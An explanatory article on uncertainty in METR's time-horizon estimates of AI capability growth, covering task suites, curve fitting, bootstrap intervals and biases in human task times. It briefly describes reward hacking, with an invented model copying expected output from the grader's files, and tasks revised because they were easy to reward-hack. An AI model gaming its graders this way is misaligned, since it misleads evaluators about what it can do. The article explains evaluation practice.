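# Uncertainty and reproducibility in estimates of how fast AI capabilities grow

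## What a capability growth figure is and how it is made

A capability growth figure is an estimate of how fast AI systems are getting better at some kind of work. Most are given as a doubling time, the number of months it takes for a measured quantity to double. The best known comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. Headline writers tend to turn it into a claim that AI abilities double every few months.

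METR measures progress more narrowly, by the length of the software tasks that the best models finish about half the time. Length here means the working time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Press accounts now give a doubling time of four months, e.g. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both figures describe performance on software tasks, not AI abilities in general.

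METR calls the measured length the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a statistical fit predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate and is always shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The doubling time is how long it takes the horizon of the best models to double.

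The New York Times has compared the trend to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that Moore's law tracks a physical quantity that engineers can measure directly, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that can be criticized and improved.

### From tasks to a doubling time

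In this invented example, a model called Larch attempts three tasks: repairing a broken configuration file, writing a script that converts data from one format to another, and tracing a memory leak in a large program.

A task suite is the fixed set of test tasks on which evaluators score every model. Real suites are much bigger. METR's suite of March 2025, TH1 for short, had 170 tasks. At the short end, a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds. At the long end, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks (TH1.1) in January. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a further update, with tasks that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. A program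 can check the answers to nearly all the tasks in TH1 and TH1.1, which is often not true of real work.

Next, each task needs a human time. METR pays baseliners, skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. The human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Suppose two baseliners finish Larch's conversion script in 40 and 90 minutes and a third gives up. METR excludes the failed attempt, so the task's human time is the square root of 40 × 90, or 60 minutes. Suppose also that nobody finishes the memory leak task, so an expert estimates its human time at four hours. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, 29% of the TH1.1 tasks have human times that come from an expert's estimate rather than a timed attempt.

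The model then attempts the tasks. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators put it inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools (such as a command line) and manages its steps. They also have to draw out the model's full ability through the choice of scaffold, prompts, budgets and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. METR elicits on a small development set of tasks before moving to the larger test set, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each attempt at a task is a run, with a time limit and a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per task, and METR now makes six.

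Every run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold meant to match human performance, and a run below it counts as a failure. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, i.e. passing the automatic scoring without doing the task as intended. Suppose Larch passes seven of eight runs on the conversion script, but in one of those seven it copied the expected output from the grader's files. The reviewers would change that run to a failure.

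| Task | Human time | Runs passed | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | 15 minutes | 8 of 8 | 99% |
| Conversion script | 1 hour | 6 of 8 | 77% |
| Memory leak | 4 hours | 1 of 8 | 11% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In the form Kwa and colleagues use, the probability of success is

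p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the task's human time, β sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half, which is why h is the 50% time horizon. The computer searches for the h and β that best match the observed passes and failures. For Larch, h comes out at about 1 hour 40 minutes, and the same curve crosses 80% at about 56 minutes. No task in the example takes 1 hour 40 minutes. The horizon is a prediction for a task of that length, interpolated from the tasks on either side. It is also touchy in so small a suite: had the reviewers missed the copied answer, Larch's horizon would have been about two hours.

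The method borrows from item response theory, a family of statistical models used in many school tests, which estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans instead of estimating it from the AI models' answers, so the result can be expressed in minutes and hours.

A growth rate needs at least one more model. Suppose an older model, Alder, came out a year before Larch and had a horizon of 25 minutes. Going from 25 to 100 minutes in twelve months is two doublings, so the doubling time is six months. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time from 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, because steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates play no part in estimating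 the horizons themselves, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the success curves.

The line gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. A 95% confidence interval is computed so that, if the whole sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Kwa and colleagues estimated theirs with a bootstrap. They resampled their data 10,000 times with replacement (first groups of similar tasks, then tasks, then runs), recomputed the doubling time each time and used the spread of the results to get the interval. People often quote the doubling time without the interval, the success rate or the word "software".

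### Who publishes growth figures, and who relies on them

METR is one of several organisations that produce growth figures. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index can include far more tests because it isn't tied to an outside scale like human time, but that this makes a point on it harder to interpret. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models and developed Inspect, the open-source software on which METR now runs its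 tasks.

AI companies have begun to release internal figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's with METR-style horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these extrapolated horizons, and the companies' work is a different mix of tasks, so the ratios are weak evidence of whether METR measured its own tasks correctly. They do give an idea of how much a benchmark horizon can differ from a horizon for everyday work.

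Forecasters rely heavily on the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, extended the long-run doubling trend to the end of the year, which gave a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She did not take that number literally because the estimates had become so noisy, but she still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

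Growth rates are also used in company safety policy. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this as capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. METR has tried to estimate that speed from inside the company. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's central guess was about double the historical rate, and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts of superhuman AI researchers to 2027 largely because of this estimate. The policy's threshold of two is well within METR's range, and outsiders cannot narrow that range themselves because Anthropic redacted most of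 the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

Nguyen and Fithian credit the plot with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose advocates include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### What a time horizon does not mean

METR's own staff have repeatedly warned readers against overinterpreting its chart. Sydney Von Arx, a member of its technical staff, said that people are "reading too much into the graph", and the journalist Derek Thompson used the remark as the starting point for an article on myths about the chart. In January 2026 one of the original paper's main authors published a list of misinterpretations through METR, and the organisation keeps answers to common questions beside the chart.

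A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The most common mistake is to read it as two hours of unattended work by the AI. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer steps and often write code in one go. Evaluators do not score how long the AI took.

A two-hour time horizon applies only to some kinds of two-hour work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer use that depends on reading a screen. Even within software, "human time" is the time needed by someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. An engineer who already knows the code would often need much less.

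METR rejects the inference that an AI with an eight-hour horizon can do a full day's work, and so most jobs. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score, and models do worse on messier tasks. Handing over every task below the horizon would also be a mistake, because a 50% success rate is useless where errors are serious and hard to spot, and some work needs 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because although the AI may need help half as often, its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

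"Half the time" is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate on a particular task at its horizon can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs only tasks from the third it always completed would find the model far better than its horizon suggests.

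Task length also has to refer to one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault, counts as one long task.

### Level, slope and two kinds of error

METR's figures cover two quantities that are easy to confuse. The level is how capable a model is at one date (100 minutes for Larch), and the slope is how fast capability grows between dates (a doubling every six months).

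Errors also come in two kinds, random error and bias. Random error comes from chance, such as a few easier tasks in the suite, a lucky run, or an unusually quick baseliner. It shrinks as evaluators add tasks, runs and people, and they can estimate it with the bootstrap. Bias pushes results in the same direction every time, and adding more data of the same sort does not remove it. A confidence interval from a bootstrap over tasks and runs does not account for bias in the human times, because every resample uses the same human time for each task.

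How a bias affects the slope depends on which tasks it affects. If every human time in the example is twice what it should be, Larch's true horizon is 50 minutes and Alder's is 12.5. The published level is then too high by a factor of two, but the horizon still doubles twice in the year. If the error affects only the long tasks, Larch's true horizon is 50 minutes while Alder's stays at 25. The horizon then doubles only once in the year, so the published level and slope are both too high. If the human times are too long for all tasks but most inflated for short ones, the true horizons might be 80 minutes for Larch and 10 for Alder. The published figures then overstate what both models can do but understate growth, since the true doubling time is four months.

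Kwa and colleagues had the opposite problem from this last case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs whose human times are annotators' guesses. The annotators guessed too low on the easiest repairs, which probably made the weaker models look worse than they were and growth look faster. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. METR's main results had a milder error of this kind. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so the uncorrected figures had slightly overstated the growth rate as well as the horizons.

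Kwa and colleagues nonetheless trust the slope more than any single model's horizon, with good reason. If the suite contains unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together, and much of the error cancels in comparisons between models. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. ErnestScribbler reworked the human times in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

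That reanalysis could not test for a bias that changes along the scale, as would happen if METR had given its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the paper's authors at METR, has raised a related worry. The newest models' horizons depend on the longer tasks, most of which have no timing from a successful human attempt. If the estimates for these tasks are too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

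## How few long tasks widen the error

A task helps to locate a model's horizon only if the model might pass or fail it. If a model passes three-second questions 98% of the time, one more pass barely changes the estimate. With the slope of the curve held fixed, the information in one result is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing that task. This is 0.25 for a task at the 50% point and about 0.02 for one at 98%, so one task at the 50% point provides as much information as about 13 of the easy ones. Tasks far beyond the model's ability are just as uninformative. The total number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how precisely METR can measure a particular model.

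Most of the tasks in METR's suites are well below the limits of recent models. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 66 take a person no more than about a minute. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of mainly software tasks, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Only 31 take eight hours or more, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and none takes longer than 30 hours. In TH1, 14 of the 170 tasks took eight hours or more. METR turned TH1 into TH1.1 by adding 73 HCAST tasks, dropping 15 tasks and revising 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

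Even these counts exaggerate the evidence, because many tasks resemble each other. METR sorts them into about 80 families of between one and 20 similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest, so 20 similar tasks provide much less evidence than 20 unrelated ones. METR therefore divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a statistical guide to testing language models, recommends treating related questions as clusters for the same reason. Miller found that this more than tripled the standard error on some popular benchmarks.

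### From ten tasks to a factor of three

In an illustrative example, a model passes half of the tasks around its horizon, and near that point its success rate falls by about 10 percentage points each time the task length doubles. In the logistic formula, the drop per doubling at the midpoint is β × ln 2 ÷ 4, which gives a β of 0.58. This slope is realistic for a recent model. In METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is a little over an hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon, which implies almost the same β.

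Suppose the suite has ten independent tasks of about the length that the model completes half the time. The standard error of the success rate, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 10, or about 16 percentage points. If the success rate falls by 10 points with each doubling of task length, 16 points corresponds to 1.6 doublings, or a factor of about 3. If the measured horizon is 12 hours, the true one could easily be 4 or 36 hours.

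With forty tasks, the standard error falls to 8 points, which is 0.8 doublings or a factor of about 1.7. Quadrupling the number of tasks therefore only halves the error on the logarithmic scale. The true value still lies more than one standard error from the estimate about a third of the time. A 95% interval is roughly twice as wide, so even forty tasks would leave an uncertainty of about a factor of three in each direction. A steeper curve would also reduce the error. At 20 points per doubling instead of 10, ten tasks would give as precise an estimate as forty.

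More runs on the same tasks help much less. Suppose ten tasks split on average as GPT-5's did near its horizon, with a third always passed, a third always failed and the rest passed half the time. Running each task six times instead of once would reduce the standard error from 16 points to about 13. Even unlimited runs would leave it at about 13, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite.

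Throughout METR's data, repeated runs by one AI model on the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of these sets of runs were all passes or all failures. About 60% would have been if the runs were independent, with success rates given by the fitted curve. Their statistical model includes this correlation, so a pair of AI model and task doesn't gain much weight just because METR ran it more often.

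### How the bootstrap redraws the suite

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that follows the suite's division into families and tasks. For each model separately, the program draws as many families as the suite has, at random and with replacement. Some families come up two or three times, and usually more than a third are missing. Within each family drawn, the program draws tasks in the same way, then draws runs for each of those tasks. It recalculates the family weights, fits the curve to the resampled results and records the horizon. After many repetitions, it discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the horizons, and the rest span the 95% interval.

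Drawing families first keeps similar tasks together. Drawing all 228 tasks individually would treat each member of a large family as separate evidence and make the intervals too narrow.

The result is an estimate of how much the horizon could have differed if METR had assembled a new set of similar tasks and tested the model again. It does not account for uncertainty in anything that stays the same in every redraw, such as the scaffold, the type of curve or the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens the intervals by 14%. The program also cannot draw kinds of tasks that the suite does not contain.

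METR does not choose its tasks at random either. In a 2026 METR post on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's authors said that the organisation mostly makes tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two, and warned that this could introduce selection bias. A program must also be able to grade the tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily on that kind of work. A critique from December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, adds that descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public and that many of the longer ones are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which companies have commercial reasons to work on. It presents no evidence that any company trained for METR's chart. But if training has improved models more on these subjects than on other software work, both the level and the slope are too high for software work in general, and a bootstrap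 over the same tasks would not reveal this bias.

### At the edge of the suite

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes under TH1. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours, so the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate. (METR originally gave the upper limit as 20 hours 25 minutes, but the limits vary slightly each time the random bootstrap is repeated.) The limitations post says its author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Under TH1.1, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, so the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate. METR credits the narrower interval to the larger suite, which has more long tasks.

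The improvement lasted about three weeks. In February 2026 METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart. The current estimate for that model is about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to the benchmark being nearly saturated, meaning the best models pass almost all of its tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that saturation affects time horizons differently from ordinary benchmark scores. The leading models all score between 88% and 93% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, which puts them near the maximum, but a time horizon has no maximum. Once a model passes some of the hardest tasks in METR's suite, the upper side of its interval depends on the few that it still fails. When a redraw misses several of those failures, few remain to bring the curve down, so it crosses 50% far beyond the length of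 the longest task. The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, more than twice the length of METR's longest task.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, which he remembered as about 14.5 hours, to eight hours or 20.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. A model with a 16-hour horizon and the slope from the illustrative example would pass about 41% of 30-hour tasks. The suite would then contain no tasks that the model should reliably fail, so METR would have to infer where reliable failure begins from tasks the model passes almost as often as 16-hour ones.

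Random error of this size can make recent growth look faster or slower than it is. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. A trend drawn through record-holders is also probably somewhat exaggerated, because a model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record, and luck can add more to a score as estimates get noisier. It is unclear how much this affects METR's chart, because a task suite that happens to be easy helps every model, not just the record-holder.

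Longer tasks would solve much of the problem, but they are expensive. METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to make it. METR's author concedes that the team did the minimum work needed for a sufficiently robust result, because writing and timing tasks was so expensive. That was enough to establish the original long-run trend, but it is less adequate now that readers want to know how one new model compares with the last. The title of METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes the phrase "getting harder to measure".

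### What happened when the tasks changed

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 was a practical test of how much the choice of tasks matters. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows seven of these horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
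| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Six of the seven new estimates lie within the old intervals. This supports the intervals less than it seems to, because they describe how the estimates might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. Most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1, so the estimates should have moved less than with all new tasks. Even so, the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell just below its old interval.

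METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but this seems to have mattered less than the change in tasks. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new. On the new tasks, it had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new. METR thinks it likely that the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. If so, the two suites measure slightly different things, and a bootstrap within either suite cannot capture that difference. The estimated horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer models rose, which also made measured growth faster.

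METR found a similar sensitivity when it removed the public tasks, which make up 34 of the suite's 228 and include all five from RE-Bench. For most models, this changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, but for Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of this came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had passed none of its runs on one of these problems, a quarter on two others and half on a fourth. Opus 4.6 passed every run on three of the four and 86% on the other. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can have a large effect on one model's horizon. This seems more likely than that Anthropic had trained the model on the published tasks, which would make both its level and recent growth look too high. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good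 at other tasks that involve optimising something, as these do. The lower figure is still well inside the bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so in this case the interval was wide enough to cover a difference this large.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

*How to game the METR plot* uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, to illustrate the problem of having few long tasks. TH1 had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, which would suggest a horizon above one hour. But it passed none of its runs on the only six tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the fitted horizon down to 59 minutes.

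Most of the six were cybersecurity contests. One guess in the critique is that Anthropic had avoided training the model in a field with obvious dangers. If it is right, the 59-minute estimate was too low for other kinds of software work, and growth after early 2025 looked faster than it was. A reader of the critique pointed out that small differences in score also mattered later in the year. Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's horizon under TH1, but their overall scores were 75% and 70%, a gap of eight or nine tasks out of 170.

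With only six tasks, the error bars themselves can be unreliable. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova found that the usual formula for a standard error, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives intervals that are too narrow on small benchmarks. They recommend methods that work with small samples, such as Bayesian intervals. If a model passes none of the six tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. A bootstrap that resamples only these six tasks also gives zero, because redrawing six failures can only produce more failures. An exact 95% interval for the pass rate would run from 0% to 46%, assuming the tasks are independent.

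The person who wrote METR's limitations post agreed in a comment that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of the list of problems. But the post, published a month later, relies on the fact that some of the error cancels when models attempt the same tasks. If the six tasks were unusually hard for their length, they held back other models too.

Evaluators can take advantage of this with a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between two models task by task instead of comparing their total scores. Suppose an older model passes 16 of 40 tasks (40%) and a newer one passes 22 (55%). Each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. If the models had attempted different tasks, the 15-point gap would have a standard error of 11 points and could easily be chance. But suppose they attempted the same tasks, and the newer model passed all 16 that the older one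 passed and six more. The standard error of the gap is then less than 6 points. If the models were equally good, one of them would pass all six of the tasks on which their results differed only about once in 32 times.

In general, the variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two scores and the covariance, Cov, measures how far they rise and fall together from task to task. Miller, who also recommends paired comparison, found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' results on popular benchmarks. For two scores with equal variance, correlations in that range reduce the standard error of the difference by between 16% and 45%. Nguyen and Fithian's 2026 reanalysis follows both parts of Miller's advice. It compares success curves through paired differences and takes the 79 families, not the 228 tasks, as the size of the sample.

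METR used a paired test to check its change of software. Across the tasks, o3 scored significantly higher with the old system, even though its intervals on the old tasks, 49 to 171 minutes with one system and 39 to 150 with the other, overlapped almost completely. The intervals on METR's chart can hide differences between models in the same way, because METR computes each one separately. Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly on the tasks they both attempted.

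Pairing is better for establishing which of two models is ahead than for measuring the lead. The lead in hours still depends on the slope of the curve and on which tasks METR chose. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's under TH1 and 1.5 times under TH1.1. The limitations post describes the gain in precision as small, and its author sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

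The errors also cancel only where models have similar strengths and weaknesses. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell by 40% and most other models' estimates changed by less than 10%, so its lead over them shrank by nearly as much as its own estimate. Unlike Opus 4.6, the other models had not done unusually well on RE-Bench, so their estimates had no matching error to cancel.

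## How human task times are set and how wrong they can be

A model's horizon depends on the human times as much as on the model's results. If METR has the wrong human time for a task, it plots runs on that task at the wrong length when fitting the success curve, even if it scored them correctly.

### How METR times a task

For HCAST tasks, baseliners work in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR records their screens and audio so reviewers can catch cheating, and discards attempts that break the rules, for example by using a forbidden AI tool. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

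Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 30, 40 and 180 minutes. The human time is the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 30 × 40 × 180, or 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 83 minutes because the slowest person raises it so much. The geometric mean suits these data better because completion times are roughly log-normal, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes. This means that someone who takes three times as long as is typical is about as common as someone who takes a third as long.

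METR handles the two smaller sets of tasks differently. Its staff timed the tasks of under a minute three or four times each, using a web app that stops the clock when the person picks an answer. On the RE-Bench problems, baseliners tried to get the best score they could. METR set the human time for these problems at eight hours and used the average score of people who had spent seven to nine hours as the pass mark.

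When no baseliner has completed a task, researchers estimate its time from evidence such as informal test runs and the times for similar tasks. Kwa and colleagues used such estimates for 21 tasks, or 12% of the suite. The share rose to 29% in TH1.1, and most of the longest tasks have estimated times. The table takes its count of timed tasks from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and its count for the long tasks from METR.

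| Tasks in TH1.1 | Timed | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Under about a minute | 66 | 0 |
| Other tasks under eight hours | 91 | 40 |
| Eight hours or more | 5 | 26 |

The five timed long tasks are probably the five RE-Bench problems, since METR classes those as timed and assigns each a time of eight hours. (In TH1 there were six of each.) If so, METR has no measured time for any task longer than eight hours. Cotra cites the guesswork in the long tasks as one reason recent horizons are so much noisier than those of 2025.

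### Few attempts and missing failures

METR estimated the noise in its human times by comparing successful attempts at the same task. According to its March 2026 analysis, 80% of single attempts are within a factor of about three of the true time. To check its estimated times, METR looked at tasks that someone had estimated before a baseliner succeeded, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of about four of the true time. So if a researcher estimates that a task takes 16 hours, there is about an 80% chance that the true time is between 4 and 64 hours.

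Averaging several attempts reduces the error in a task's estimated time. In the original suite, timed tasks had between three and four successful attempts on average, although METR counts a task as timed if it has only one. With three attempts, METR's noise figures imply that 80% of geometric means are within a factor of about 1.8 of the true time. The errors can be in either direction, and for a model in the middle of the scale they mostly cancel across tasks.

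More attempts would be expensive. At METR's pay rates of $50 to $100 an hour, the 2,529 hours would have cost roughly $130,000 to $250,000 before bonuses. Thomas Kwa, replying to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), said that METR had already spent more than $150,000.

Dropping failed attempts makes the human times too short. If three of six people finish a task in about two hours and the other three give up after five hours, METR would record about two hours. Shorter human times give the models shorter horizons, so this error makes AI look less capable than it is.

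Kwa and colleagues based the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 286 successful attempts. They give the total number of attempts as about 460 in one place and 558 in another, so they left out 38% or 49% of attempts, depending on which total is used. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 took failed attempts into account, which raised the models' horizons by 28–47%.

The failures also affect what a 50% success rate means, because the baseliners METR paid did not always succeed either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI success rates directly with the baseliners' and, from that comparison, forecasts that models will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR has given the human success rates little weight because, it argues, baseliners had poor incentives to finish long tasks. That is a fair reason for caution,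 since someone may give up on a ten-hour task because the pay isn't worth it, even if they could do it.

### Who the baseliners were

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin objects that METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The HCAST project used 140 people, who each attempted about four tasks. Witkin argues that about three people per task, all from one social circle, can't support a claim about how long "humans" take.

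The small number of people per task is the less serious part of this objection, because random differences between people can average out over a hundred or so tasks, but a difference shared by the whole group does not. It isn't obvious which way recruitment biases the results. Most baseliners had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and if they were faster than ordinary professionals, METR's human times are too short and its horizons too low. But the HCAST team acknowledged that it sometimes gave people tasks only loosely related to their expertise. That would make the human times too long and the horizons too high, and Witkin thinks this effect is larger.

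Witkin also objects that baseliners were paid by the hour, so they earned more by taking longer. There were two bonuses to counteract this. Everyone who completed a task got half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on it, and the fastest person got a further bonus at the full rate.

For a baseliner earning $80 an hour on a task that takes five hours on average, the bonuses would be $200 for finishing and $400 for finishing first. An extra hour earns another $80, so taking longer pays unless it lowers the chance of finishing first by at least 20 percentage points. If three baseliners compete and their times vary as much as METR's noise estimate implies, a typical baseliner who takes six hours instead of five lowers their chance of finishing first by only about seven points. Witkin is right that the bonuses were too small to make speed pay on a single task. But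 someone who finishes early can start another task and earn another bonus, and METR asks baseliners to work as quickly as possible. Slow work would make horizons too high, but Witkin doesn't estimate by how much.

### People who are new to the work

METR says its human times are probably too long for experts who already know the work. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained the code. If the same ratio applied to the main suite, a five-hour horizon would correspond to between 17 minutes and an hour of work for an insider. The ratio is probably smaller for the main suite, because METR designs those tasks to need little background knowledge.

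Whether this is an error depends on whom the model is meant to match. The AI agents were also new to the code, and their success on the repairs fitted the contractors' times but was lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR's horizons are therefore a reasonable guide to what a model can do in place of a new freelancer, but they greatly overstate what it can do in place of an engineer who knows the project.

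Baseliners also spend time on things other than the task. METR staff watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin cites this as evidence that the human times are inflated, and for short tasks they clearly are. Five minutes of reading can double the length of a five-minute task but adds only about 2% to a four-hour one. The extra time therefore inflates the horizons of older models more than those of newer ones, which makes growth look slower than it is.

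### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimated

Even if human task times are as likely to be overestimated as underestimated, the longest estimates will tend to be too long. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that really take four hours, eight that take 12 hours, and none that take longer. The person estimating the times gets half of each group right, makes a quarter three times too long, and makes a quarter three times too short. Ten of the four-hour tasks then appear to take 12 hours, and two of the 12-hour tasks appear to take 36. Of the 16 estimates of 12 hours or more, 12 are too long and none is too short.

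A strong model will pass many of the four-hour tasks that METR has labelled as 12-hour ones, so its fitted curve falls more slowly and its 50% horizon comes out too long. Errors in the labels also make the 80% horizon too short, because some hard tasks are given short human times and a model that fails them looks unreliable on short work.

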